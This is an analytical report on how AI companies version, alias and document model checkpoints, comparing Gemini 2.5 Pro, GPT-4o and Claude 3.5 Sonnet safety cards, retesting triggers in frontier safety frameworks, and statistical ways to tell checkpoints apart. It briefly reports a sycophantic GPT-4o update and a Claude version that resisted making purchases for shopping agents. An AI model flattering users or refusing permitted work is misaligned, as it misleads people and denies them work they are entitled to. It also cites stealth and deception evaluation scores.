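Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March without a model card. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that critics considered this a breach of commitments Google had made to the US government in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. By then Google had been charging for the preview version for five days. Google published the card on 16 April, 22 days after the experimental release.

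Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had criticised the model card's information on safety evaluations as "meager". Google called any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments "inaccurate", and said that a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version of the model family was available.

In the April text of its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google says it ran all the ability benchmarks on `gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25`, but for the safety results it gives only the product name, "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview". The safety results presumably belong to the March version, the only one Google had released by then. However, Google describes them as coming from the training and development phase, so some could come from an earlier checkpoint.

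The April card has no results for dangerous abilities, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Google says it tested for these before release under its Frontier Safety Framework, and promises a separate report "coming soon".

### The May card: new safety scores for both versions

Google updated the model card on the day of the redirect, and the surviving copy of the revised card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), is dated 9 May. According to a footnote on its first page, Google renamed the model previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" to "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)" and called the new one "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview (05-06)".

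Readers who knew the April card could easily make a mistake here, because "Preview" now referred to a different model. The ID developers had been using, `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, added to the confusion by combining "preview" with the old version's date. On 10 May, the right results for a developer using this ID were in the 05-06 column if they used the Gemini API and the 03-25 column if they used Vertex AI.

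Google ran its automated safety tests on both versions and compared each with an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro 002. The table shows the differences in percentage points. A negative number in the first three rows means fewer violations of Google's policies than the older model, and a positive number in the last two means an improvement.

| Test | April card | May card, March version | May card, May version |
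| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety of text answers | −3.6 | −7.0 | −8.6 |
| Safety in several languages | −2.1 | −2.14 | −1.87 |
| Safety of answers about images | −4.2 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Tone of refusals | +5.7 | +5.7 | +7.9 |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6 | +4.3 | +10.9 |

The March version's scores changed between the two cards, although the model itself did not change. Google says it had improved its tests, so results in different cards are not directly comparable. Two of the five scores match the April ones after rounding, which suggests that Google carried them over or that those tests changed very little.

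The side-by-side columns in the May card are valuable because they compare the two versions on the same tests. The new version did better than the old one on safety with images and on following instructions, and only its score in several languages was worse, by about a quarter of a point. Someone who had instead compared the new version with the April card would have wrongly concluded that the update made Gemini less safe with images (−2.8 against −4.2) and worse at following instructions (+10.9 against +12.6).

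Google repeated less of its assurance testing, which a team separate from the model's developers uses to inform release decisions. Google had tested the March version against its safety policies across text, images and other kinds of input, and reported low violation rates. For the May version, it reports only a child-safety assessment, with similarly low rates.

### Dangerous abilities in the May card

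The May card also includes the results for dangerous abilities that were missing in April. Google had probably published some of them in a revision between the two, because the May card corrects a chart and earlier results that do not appear in the April text.

Google DeepMind calls the danger levels in its framework critical capability levels, and it sets an alert threshold below each one. If the March version scored below an alert threshold, a later version could reach the critical level only by improving by more than the gap between the two. Google assumes that models don't improve that much between its regular rounds of testing, so it treats a score below the threshold as sufficient for versions released before the next round.

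By this reasoning, Google carried over the March results on weapons knowledge, machine-learning research and deception. In cybersecurity, the March version had already passed the threshold for one critical level, "Cyber Uplift Level 1", at which a model would cut the cost of major attacks to a tenth or less. Because this left no safety margin, Google repeated some of the cyber tests on the May version. The May version solved 22 of 48 challenges, compared with 21 for the March version, and Google concluded that it had not reached the critical level.

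This is a sensible way to decide which tests to repeat, and Google states openly where it did not test the new version. The benchmark scores support the argument better for biology than for machine-learning research. The May version was slightly worse at science, so a sudden rise in dangerous biological knowledge would have been surprising. But machine-learning research depends heavily on programming, which Google had deliberately improved. The score for fixing real software faults had hardly moved, which is some reassurance, but rerunning the research tasks would have given better evidence.

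Google states that the May version reached neither of its two critical levels for cyberattacks. One of these, "Cyber Autonomy Level 1", concerns carrying out attacks with little or no human help, and Google tests for it with a separate set of hacking challenges. The model card gives results on those challenges only for the March version, so Google relied at least partly on the older checkpoint for this level.

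Google did not apply its new names consistently. In the detailed discussion, "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" often still means the March version. For example, Google reports that the "Preview" had no successes on 8 of 11 tests of situational awareness (a model's ability to work out and use facts about its own circumstances), but the summary table lists "N/A" for the May version in that area. A reader who took the footnote literally would wrongly conclude that Google had run those tests on the May version.

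Google also revised the March version's results. It recalculated the score on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, using METR's method, and replaced the deception results with ones from newer tests. The table now gives an average RE-Bench score of 0.73, where 1 corresponds to a good human-written solution, but the text still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance. Google may have overlooked that sentence when it corrected the score.

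### The technical report and "up to version 06-05"

The Gemini Team's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the fuller technical report on the whole model family, covers the June version. It includes data retrieved on 16 June, so it came out at least eleven days after Google released the June preview. Google ran its full set of frontier tests on Gemini 2.5 Pro and again found that the model reached no critical capability level, though it still exceeded the alert threshold for Cyber Uplift Level 1.

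Google's version labels in *Gemini 2.5* are less precise than those in the May card. The heading of the results table reads "up to version 06-05", while the text has "up to version 06-17". Both probably refer to the same checkpoint, since the stable model of 17 June was unchanged from the June preview. "Up to" could mean that Google tested every version, or that it combined results from several.

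Comparing the results with those in the May card helps a little. Where three numbers appear together, they are for easy, medium and hard challenges.

| Test | March version | May version | Technical report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapons knowledge | Critical level not reached | Carried over | Critical level not reached |
| Autonomous hacking | 75/76, 10/13, 1/13 | No new result | 74/76, 11/13, 1/13 |
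| Broader cyber skills | 6/8, 11/28, 4/12 | 5/8, 13/28, 4/12 | 7/8, 14/28, 6/12 |
| Machine-learning research | Average score 0.73 | Carried over | Best attempts at 50–125% of the best expert solution |
| Stealth | 2/5 | Carried over | 2/5 |
| Situational awareness | 2/11 | Carried over | 2/11 |

The cyber results in the report don't match those of either earlier version, so Google must have run those tests again, most likely on the June checkpoint. The phrase "up to" can't mean that the report gives the best score of any version, because the number of easy hacking challenges solved fell from 75 to 74. The deception results are the same as in March. Google may have repeated the tests and got the same totals, or reused the old results. Google also changed how it reported the machine-learning research score, so we can't tell from the figures whether the model improved in that area.

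The broader cyber skills matter most because Gemini had passed an alert threshold in this area. The June version solved 27 of the 48 challenges, six more than the March version. It solved half of the hard ones, which Google considers to be at the level of an experienced professional. With so few challenges, the size of the improvement is uncertain, but a program that still requested the March preview after 26 June was using a model that had done noticeably better on these tests.

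The report gives Google's assurance results without version labels, either for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash or for the whole family. Both models broke Google's content policies at low rates overall, but more often in answers about images than with other kinds of input, and slightly more often when their reasoning was visible. The family met or exceeded the child-safety standards Google had set for release. By 9 May, the May version had gone through only the child-safety part of this testing, and the results don't show whether it ever went through the rest.

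### Which of the old cards survived

Google used the same file name for the April and May versions of the preview card, and the file on its server now contains the 9 May text. A copy of the April version survives on another website, Rivista AI. Without that copy, readers could not easily discover that the published safety scores for the March version had changed, because the May card does not repeat the old figures.

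The current model card dates from ten days after the stable release. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page for Vertex AI customers lists the stable model as the only version and gives its retirement date as 16 October 2026. The separate results for the March and May checkpoints are in the old preview card, under a model name that Google no longer offers.

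## How could users tell which checkpoint they were using?

Developers could usually choose a fixed version by its dated model ID, and in most cases could also look up which version had answered. People who used the ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini apps had much less information. They knew the product's name and the date of the conversation, which they could compare with the company's announcements.

### Aliases and advance notice

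OpenAI moved the alias `gpt-4o` from the May snapshot to the August one on 2 October 2024. OpenAI said it would typically email developers who used undated names two weeks before such a change. *Reminder* (2024), a notice on its developer forum, repeated the date two days beforehand. Developers who wanted to keep using the May snapshot had to request `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` by name.

That was reasonable notice, but OpenAI's documentation was confusing about which snapshot `gpt-4o` pointed to next. OpenAI's *Models*, from late 2024, describes `gpt-4o` as pointing to the latest version, but a table in the same document shows it pointing to the August snapshot and lists the November one as the latest. A developer who read only the description would have attributed every `gpt-4o` answer from late November onwards to the wrong snapshot.

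Developers also had trouble finding out afterwards when an alias had moved. In the forum thread *Where can I check the model alias updates?*, one developer asked when `gpt-4o` had started pointing to the August snapshot. Another user posted an undated list of aliases and their current targets, then recalled that the switch had come about a month after the August release. It had actually come after eight weeks, so anyone who used that reply to label old test results would have attributed most of September's answers to the wrong snapshot.

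Developers could not freeze the faster-moving alias, `chatgpt-4o-latest`. OpenAI promised to keep dated versions available for at least three months after an update, but it excluded this alias. OpenAI's *ChatGPT-4o* documentation lists only one snapshot behind `chatgpt-4o-latest`, which is `chatgpt-4o-latest` itself. The company had said it would bring the March 2025 improvements to a dated model, but the forum user's list, which is recent enough to include GPT-5, has no GPT-4o text snapshot later than November 2024. The March checkpoint itself apparently never got a dated ID. Willison (2025) noted that this checkpoint had reached second place on the LM Arena leaderboard, where its entry combined the alias with a date.

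OpenAI recommended other models for most programs and described `chatgpt-4o-latest` as a way to test its latest improvements for chat. That is a fair use for an alias whose checkpoint can change, but it was also the only way for outside researchers to run automated tests on the model in ChatGPT. A researcher who repeated a test a month later might get a different checkpoint.

Anthropic put "latest" in its alias, `claude-3-5-sonnet-latest`, so developers could see that they were choosing automatic upgrades. OpenAI used the shortest and most obvious name, `gpt-4o`, for the alias it redirected to newer versions.

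Google's promises in early 2025 were weaker. In March, it warned that it could swap an experimental model for another "without prior notice". But when it redirected the paid preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro two months later, the free experimental ID kept leading to the March checkpoint. The experimental ID was therefore more stable than the paid preview, despite coming with less assurance, until Google closed it.

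### What the version fields guarantee

When a program sends a request to OpenAI, the response includes a field called `model`. If the program requested an alias, this field shows which dated version answered, and OpenAI recommended using it to check where an alias pointed.

OpenAI's responses could also include `system_fingerprint`, a code for the combination of weights, hardware setup and other settings that produced the answer. OpenAI meant developers to use it with a fixed seed, the number that determines the random choices a model makes while writing. If the fingerprint changes, something in that combination has changed, but developers can't tell from the code whether it was, for example, the weights or a routine adjustment to the servers.

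Google's equivalent of `model` is `modelVersion`, which was accurate on the Gemini API in May 2025. It showed the May version once the redirect was in place. The developer in *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* used it to confirm that the experimental ID still led to the March version.

The version field was less useful on Vertex AI in 2026. A developer whose program used the alias `gemini-flash-latest` reported in *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI* that the field just returned the alias. A separate request for the model's details returned its version as "default".

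A developer can send an alias to Anthropic's *Get a Model* service and receive the full model ID. The result applies to the time of the request, so a developer who wants to know which model an alias pointed to last month needs to have saved the result then.

| Field or service | What a developer learns | What remains unknown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's `model` | The dated snapshot behind an alias such as `gpt-4o` | Changes to filters and other components around the model |
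| OpenAI's `system_fingerprint` | Whether the serving setup has changed | Which part of it changed |
| Google's `modelVersion` | The version that answered, on the Gemini API in May 2025 | The version behind an alias, in the 2026 Vertex AI report |
| Anthropic's Get a Model | The model ID an alias stands for now | What the alias stood for earlier |

The company supplies all of these labels. They are good evidence, because a company has little to gain from mislabelling its own responses, but a developer who distrusts the company can't confirm that a label is accurate from the label alone.

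The limit on answer length gave users an independent way to narrow down which GPT-4o snapshot they were using. The May snapshot could write at most 4,096 tokens in one answer, while the August and November snapshots could write up to 16,384. An answer longer than 4,096 tokens therefore ruled out the May snapshot, but could have come from either of the other two.

### Dates and announcements in the chat apps

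The ChatGPT menu showed "GPT-4o" through every update, so users depended on OpenAI's announcements, which sometimes came late. Digital Trends' *There’s something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* (2024) quotes a post on X from 12 August 2024 in which OpenAI told users that a new GPT-4o model had been in ChatGPT "since last week". OpenAI's release notes list the update under 12 August.

Because of the delay, the new model could have reached ChatGPT shortly before or shortly after the GPT-4o system card came out on 8 August. The release notes alone would suggest that it arrived four days after the card.

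When OpenAI updated GPT-4o again in March 2025, Willison complained that the release notes were "limited to a single tweet". OpenAI's release notes now have a much fuller entry for that update. For most dates, users can identify the model in an old conversation by finding the last update before it in those notes. This doesn't work around a gradual rollout. While OpenAI was introducing its sycophantic update over two days in April 2025, and again while it was withdrawing the update, two people chatting at the same moment could have had different checkpoints.

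Users of the Claude and Gemini apps could use dates in the same way, because Anthropic and Google announced new versions on their websites on the day of release. They still had to assume that the app changed on the same day as the service for developers.

Asking a model about recent events to find its training cutoff rarely helped users identify the checkpoint. OpenAI gives October 2023 as the cutoff for all three dated GPT-4o snapshots, and both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet have a cutoff of April 2024. Such questions could have revealed the GPT-4o update of January 2025, when OpenAI moved the cutoff in ChatGPT to June 2024. Even then, OpenAI's documentation for `chatgpt-4o-latest` could have misled a user who checked it, because it still listed October 2023.

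Apps from other companies could add to the confusion. The thread *Incorrect gemini-2.5-pro-exp-3-25 model listed or running* reports that a user of Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI models, chose the experimental March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, then hovered over the name and saw the June preview listed as the model in use. The thread closed without an explanation, so either the label or the model may have been wrong.

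### What to call the upgraded Sonnet

Anthropic's dated IDs distinguished the two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in programs, but people also needed names they could use in conversation. Anthropic called the October model "upgraded" in its announcement and "Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New)" in its tables. On Google's and Amazon's cloud services, it listed the June model as v1 and the October model as v2, as in `claude-3-5-sonnet-v2@20241022`. "Version 2" would have been the clearest name, but Anthropic used it only in these IDs.

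Some people made up their own names for new versions. The blogger thezvi chose 3.5.1 in *Claude Sonnet 3.5.1 and Haiku 3.5*, which also reprinted an argument about the model's name between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, and Sam McAllister of Anthropic. Yudkowsky asked why Anthropic had not called a substantially different model "Claude 3.6 Sonnet", or anything else new. He also suggested showing people the label 3.5.1 while programs still requested plain 3.5.

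McAllister admitted that the name was not perfect. He pointed out that developers had IDs that included a date, that the upgrade changed nothing for them automatically, and that they could use the "latest" alias if they wanted automatic upgrades. He thought that 3.5 was already a poor name, that another decimal would add to the confusion, and that people would also have complained about 3.5.1 or 3.75. He said Anthropic would return to "proper nomenclature" when it had new models.

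Yudkowsky agreed that this was better than the worst case but asked why people who wanted to discuss the upgrade should have to invent the terminology themselves. I think his argument was stronger on this point. McAllister's answer works for software, which can use a string such as `claude-3-5-sonnet-20241022`, but it doesn't help someone writing a news article or labelling a chart.

Beth Barnes of METR, who publicly asked Anthropic to fix its naming, had trouble distinguishing the versions by name when she described a graph in *METR Updates & Research Directions*, saying "Claude Sonnet versus Claude Sonnet". METR's later labels, "(Old)" and "(New)", were clear at the time, but the "new" 3.5 stopped being the newest Sonnet when Anthropic released the next one as 3.7. That number also avoided a clash with the unofficial name "3.6".

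Some heavy users also disliked the word "upgraded". One who writes as Janus thought the two models were closely related, but more like different forks than an old and an improved version. Janus found their text-based drawings very similar in style, while the October model seemed less perfectionist, less predictable and much less inclined to refuse. But another user, Nearcyan, found that his online shopping agents worked better on the June model, because the October one resisted making purchases. Both could be right, since a company can relax one kind of refusal while tightening another, so a general impression of strictness is a poor way to tell the two checkpoints apart.

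### How developers compared Google's endpoints

In May 2025, developers wanted to know whether Vertex AI still offered the March checkpoint of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The response metadata indicated that it did. After the redirect on the Gemini API, one developer would not rely on Google's label and ran a test. *Urgent Feedback & Call for Correction* describes this test.

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance enters into the choice. At temperature 0, the model should always take the most probable token. The developer used temperature 0 and a fixed seed, to make the answers as repeatable as possible, and sent requests to three dated IDs. For each one the developer compared:

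- the text of the answer;
- the number of tokens;
- the log-probabilities, which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens.

The log-probabilities are the most sensitive of these. Suppose two checkpoints both answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, but one gives the word a probability of 90% and the other 95%. Their log-probabilities differ, at about −0.105 and −0.051, even though the text is the same.

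The March preview's results matched those of the experimental March ID exactly and were completely different from the May preview's. The developer concluded that the March and May previews were "definitely NOT the same model" and that Google had not redirected the March preview on Vertex AI.

#### Why different answers don't prove different weights

Even at temperature 0, the same weights can produce different answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of a sum can affect its result. In ordinary double-precision arithmetic,

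(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 = 0.6000000000000001

0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) = 0.6

A company's servers process many customers' requests together, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how many requests there are. The effect is tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks higher. The model then continues from different text.

Small risks add up over a long answer. If rounding changes one token in a thousand, the chance that a 500-token answer comes out the same twice is

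0.999^500 ≈ 0.61,

so about four answers in ten would differ although the weights were identical. (The rate of one in a thousand is invented for illustration.)

Changes to the software around a model can have larger effects. Anthropic's guide to model IDs tells developers that if a previously stable model starts to behave differently, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI fixed a fault in how GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna encoded images. It advised developers who used images to rerun their evaluations, though the model IDs had stayed the same.

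Identical results are much stronger evidence that two checkpoints are the same than different results are that they differ. If two related checkpoints chose the same token 99% of the time, the chance that they would write the same 500-token answer would be 0.99^500, or less than 1%, and matching log-probabilities throughout would be even less likely.

In the Vertex AI test, two separate IDs gave identical results, so rounding errors did not overwhelm the comparison under these settings. The complete difference between March and May is therefore convincing evidence that the models differed, especially as Google had announced the May version as a new model.

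The test couldn't rule out, though, that Google had moved both March IDs on Vertex AI to some third checkpoint. The developer compared IDs on Vertex AI with each other, after Google had closed the experimental ID on the Gemini API, so the two March IDs would still have matched each other and differed from the May preview. There is no sign that Google did this. Comparing the results with answers saved in April under the same settings would have ruled it out. The developer also didn't report how many prompts the test used or how often each was repeated.

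#### A test without a control

The developer who could not find out what `gemini-flash-latest` meant on Vertex AI tried a similar comparison, using seven prompts at temperature 0. The alias's output exactly matched that of Gemini 2.5 Flash on five prompts and that of Gemini 3 Flash on four. The developer concluded that the alias led to a third model.

The figures don't establish that. Nobody had sent the seven prompts to the alias twice to see how often it matched itself. If the answers were long and rounding caused as many changes as in the example above, the alias would match itself on only about four of the seven prompts. If it had matched itself on all seven, five matches out of seven would have been good evidence of a different model or setup.

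The figures also show that a matching short answer can be weak evidence of which checkpoint produced it. One pair of IDs matched on five of the seven prompts and another pair on four, so all three IDs gave exactly the same text on at least two prompts.

#### Testing many answers at once

A two-sample test checks whether two endpoints differ by more than random variation would explain. The tester collects many answers from each endpoint at an ordinary temperature and measures how much the two collections differ. The tester then pools the answers, splits them at random into two new groups, and measures the difference again. Repeating the random split thousands of times shows how large a difference chance alone tends to produce. If the original difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the tester concludes that the endpoints behave differently.

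With this rule, two identical endpoints will set off a false alarm about 5% of the time. The chance of missing a real difference depends on its size and on the number of answers. Suppose a prompt asks for a colour, and one checkpoint answers "blue" 60% of the time and another 45%. To detect this difference four times out of five, the tester needs roughly

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) / 0.15² ≈ 170

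answers from each endpoint. If the second checkpoint answers "blue" 55% of the time, the number rises to about 1,530.

This is cheap with short prompts. At GPT-4o's price of $2.50 per million input tokens, 340 prompts of 50 tokens cost about 4 cents, and 3,060 cost less than 40 cents. Testing how a model handles long documents is more expensive. At 100,000 tokens per prompt, 340 prompts would cost $85.

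One prompt is rarely enough to tell two checkpoints apart, because both may answer it the same way. But testing each of 20 prompts separately at the 5% level gives a 64% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95^20), so it is better to combine the answers in a single test.

The method can't distinguish new weights from a new filter or new system instructions. That may not matter much to someone checking whether an old safety result still applies, since any of these can change how the model responds to a dangerous request. A more serious limitation is that the tester needs answers from the old version, and outsiders can't collect more once the company has withdrawn it.

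Repeated sampling has also become more important because a two-sample test requires only the model's answers, and the settings used in the Vertex AI test are disappearing. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, does not let developers set the temperature or see log-probabilities. Google deprecated the temperature setting for Gemini in July 2026.

### Model names in 2026

The three companies now differ more in how they name models than they did in 2024.

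| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed version | `claude-sonnet-4-6` | `gemini-3.6-flash` ("usually") | `gpt-5.1-2025-11-13` |
| An alias that moves | `claude-sonnet-4-5` | `gemini-flash-latest` | `chat-latest` |
| After withdrawal | Requests returned an error in 2025 | Google often sends requests to a newer model | OpenAI stops accepting requests |

Anthropic makes the firmest promise, although its names look inconsistent. `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` names one fixed snapshot. Anthropic promises not to change the weights or configuration behind an ID of the second kind and to release any update under a new ID. It says that many people wrongly believe undated IDs lead to the newest version, which is understandable because they did in the previous generation.

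Google sorts its model IDs into stable, preview, latest and experimental. It says stable models "usually don't change". A "latest" alias switches to each new release, and in July 2026 Google promised an email two weeks before each switch. By October, Google was promising the email only for "breaking changes". Google uses that phrase in its changelog for changes that can stop a program from working, such as a new request format. If the phrase means the same here, Google could replace the model behind an alias with one that refuses different requests without sending an email.

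Google publishes the dates when it switches these aliases to another version. Such dates would have answered the question developers asked about `gpt-4o`. It switched `gemini-flash-latest` on 21 January 2026 and again on 19 May. On Vertex AI, however, Google Cloud lists `gemini-2.5-pro` both as an alias that updates automatically and as the stable version it points to, so a developer can't tell from the name which one a program is using.

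Stable IDs have not always kept pointing to the same model for long. Google released `gemini-3.7-flash` on 13 August 2026 and was sending its requests to `gemini-3.8-flash` eight weeks later. The changelog has no earlier entry warning of the change. Google wrote in September that it would keep serving the 2.5 models, including the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro, "until further notice". It did give notice on 2 November, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of companies' announcements. Since 1 December, requests for `gemini-2.5-pro` on the Gemini API have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash, so a researcher who tests that ID is now testing a model from a later generation and a different product line.

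OpenAI still offers dated snapshots of many models, but it announced the GPT-6 models in its changelog under undated IDs such as `gpt-6-astra`. Its moving alias, `chat-latest`, no longer includes even the name of the model family. The alias points to the latest model in ChatGPT for paying users, and OpenAI updated it in June, August, October and November 2026. OpenAI confusingly calls it a "snapshot" in these announcements. OpenAI has also continued to change models in the app without renaming them, as it did with GPT-5.2 Instant in February.

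OpenAI is now more specific about how much notice it gives before withdrawing a model. It promises at least six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or compliance requires a faster shutdown. Programs can also look up a model's shutdown date. OpenAI gave only three months' notice for the August and November snapshots of GPT-4o, announcing on 14 October 2026 that it would shut both down on 14 January 2027. Researchers can compare them directly until then.

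## When does an updated checkpoint need a new safety evaluation?

In 2024 and early 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each decided for themselves when an update needed new safety tests. Their safety frameworks had triggers for repeating tests of dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons, but not for repeating tests of ordinary conduct, such as refusing hateful requests. As far as outsiders can tell, none of the updates to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly met a trigger, though Anthropic and Google did some new testing anyway.

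### The triggers in force

The rules come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025).

| Company | Date of the rules | Trigger for new tests | Releases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 18 December 2023 | ">2x effective compute increase or major algorithmic breakthrough" | GPT-4o, May to November 2024 |
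| Anthropic | 15 October 2024 | "4x or more in Effective Compute", or six months of accumulated fine-tuning | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 |
| Google | 4 February 2025 | "regularly", and for "an exceptional increase in capabilities over previous models" | Gemini 2.5 Pro, March to June 2025 |

Effective compute combines the amount of calculation in a training run with the efficiency of the training methods. In simplified form,

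effective compute = calculations × efficiency.

A company that uses twice as many calculations and gets twice as much out of each one has raised effective compute fourfold.

This measure suits a new pre-training run better than an update, because post-training usually adds little computation to the total. If an update adds 2%, the methods would have to become 3.9 times as efficient to reach Anthropic's trigger (4 / 1.02 ≈ 3.9). Anthropic therefore also counts months of tuning, explaining that it had no metric yet for the effect of fine-tuning and other ways to get more out of a model, such as better prompts. But the same number of months can change a model by different amounts, and a productive four months can change it more than a slow eight.

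### GPT-4o

OpenAI has not published the effective compute of any GPT-4o version, so outsiders can't check the numerical trigger. A doubling seems unlikely for either later snapshot, because the August version did only slightly better in science than the May version, and the November version did worse in both science and mathematics.

The doubling was one example within OpenAI's broader promise, though, which was to test "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change". A seven-point fall in mathematics matters to a developer, but a framework for catastrophic risks is presumably meant to catch gains. The best candidate for a non-trivial gain is the August snapshot's three-point rise in graduate-level science. OpenAI did not define "non-trivial", so people could reasonably disagree about whether three points is enough.

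OpenAI may well have tested both the August and November snapshots, since its framework called for monthly internal reports on risk and a frequently updated scorecard. But it published no framework results that it identified as coming from either snapshot.

Under OpenAI's plan, an update could also weaken a model's refusals without triggering a retest, as long as the model's underlying abilities stayed the same. OpenAI planned to test models with their safeguards and also without them, to find out what the models could do at worst, but it set a retesting schedule only for the tests without safeguards.

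Nor did OpenAI specify which earlier model it would measure a doubling from. This matters when updates are frequent. Suppose a company releases six updates, about as many as GPT-4o had in ChatGPT, and each raises effective compute by 13%. None of them comes close to a doubling, but together they exceed it:

1.13^6 ≈ 2.08.

Anthropic avoids this problem by comparing each model with the last one that had a comprehensive assessment.

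### Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic's new policy took effect a week before the upgraded Sonnet came out. Under the old policy, Anthropic had promised to test for dangerous abilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute and every three months. The upgrade came out 124 days after the original Sonnet, so it would have been overdue for testing under the old three-month rule but was within the new policy's six-month limit.

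This assumes that the June 2024 tests, which Anthropic had described as voluntary, counted as a comprehensive assessment and restarted the six-month period. If they did not, the period began when the Claude 3 models came out in March and had ended by October. Anthropic said that the October models did not trigger its full protocol, which suggests that it counted the June tests.

Anthropic gave a sensible reason for the longer interval. In a passage reprinted in *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, it said that testing every three months had forced its teams to favour frequent evaluations over more thorough ones. A critic in the same discussion objected to the word "routinely" in Anthropic's promise to check whether a model had crossed a trigger, and wanted a firm commitment to a comprehensive assessment at least every six months.

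Outsiders can't check whether the Claude 3.5 Sonnet upgrade crossed the effective-compute trigger. Anthropic says it didn't, although the model's score for fixing real software faults rose from 33.4% to 49.0%. If so, a model can improve a great deal at a risk-relevant task while remaining below the trigger.

Under Anthropic's policy, "no further testing is necessary" for a model below both triggers unless the company's Responsible Scaling Officer decides otherwise. If Anthropic applied its rules correctly, it could have released the upgraded Sonnet without any new tests for dangerous abilities. The tests it ran, and those it allowed the US and UK institutes to run, went beyond what the policy required.

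### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google promised to test its most powerful models "regularly" but gave no interval. In 2024, it had aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Without a stated interval, nobody outside Google can show that a test was late.

The updates would probably have met the older standard too. The May version and the June preview came out 42 and 72 days after the first release in March, both less than three months. The May version was also not an "exceptional increase", since it did slightly worse than the March version on nine of Google's eleven benchmarks.

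Google repeated some cyber tests in May because the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an alert threshold. It then ran its full set of frontier tests for the technical report on the June version. In its framework, Google reserved the right to test more often if the safety buffer below a danger level became inadequate. This is a better basis for retesting than a fixed schedule because it depends on how close the model is to becoming dangerous.

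### "Once per model family" and "not a frontier model"

The companies also had to decide which versions to publish reports on. A Google spokesperson said in April 2025 that the company would release its fuller safety reports "once per model family" (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, worried that Google would stop publishing separate results for fine-tuned versions, such as those tailored for coding or cybersecurity. He pointed out that these versions can behave very differently from the original model.

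Google did better than Bankston feared when it released its improved coding version three weeks later, because the May card compared that version with the March one. But the full report appeared at least 83 days after the first public release, and no more than ten days before Google redirected the March and May previews to the stable model. People who used those previews had no full report for nearly all of the time the previews were available.

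OpenAI used a different argument that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card. It said the model was "not a frontier model", because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many benchmarks. It also advertised GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, which had a system card. Kahn and Nolan noted that nobody outside OpenAI could know whether GPT-4.1 exceeded the risk thresholds that GPT-4o had stayed below.

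In 2023, OpenAI promised to "evaluate all our frontier models", in a statement quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. Whether this promise covered GPT-4.1 depended on whether it counted as a "frontier" model. Because the promise was about testing, OpenAI could have kept it without publishing anything.

A decent argument supports OpenAI's position: if a stronger model is not dangerous enough to need special safeguards, a weaker one shouldn't be either. But this requires the stronger model to be better at everything relevant to the danger, which is a higher standard than being better on "many benchmarks". The argument also doesn't apply to refusals, since a less capable model can be easier to talk into answering a request it should refuse.

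### The o1 card

OpenAI's system card for o1, its December 2024 reasoning model, shows how a company can carry over results from an earlier checkpoint and tell readers it has done so. In the card, OpenAI labelled the checkpoint it tested for refusals and jailbreak resistance `o1-dec5-release`, and the one used for the framework tests and outside red teaming `o1-near-final-checkpoint`.

METR also had an earlier checkpoint, and its staff confirmed that they had tested neither the released o1 nor o1-pro, a version that uses more computation to answer.

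OpenAI explained that it thought the framework results still held because the underlying pre-trained model was the same and the later post-training had improved how well o1 followed instructions and formats. Readers could also tell which checkpoint OpenAI had tested, which it had shipped and how they differed. The GPT-4o card, published four months earlier, has no comparable explanation.

Publishing the reason also lets readers question it. A seemingly harmless change such as better format-following can matter a lot when a model works as an agent. An agent has to issue commands in an exact format, and if it gets the format wrong, it will fail a task it could otherwise do. METR called failures of this general kind "spurious". A METR researcher estimated that, with earlier models, testers could have fixed about half of them with little effort.

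If 70% of a model's failures are spurious and later training fixes half of those, 35% of all its failures disappear, even though the model has learned nothing new about hacking or AI research. OpenAI's reason was much stronger for tests of biological knowledge.

### When results for dangerous abilities carry over

A result from an old checkpoint still supports a new one if the update can't have closed the gap to the danger threshold. Let s be the old model's true level of ability, d the most that the update could have added, and T the threshold. The result carries over if

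s + d < T.

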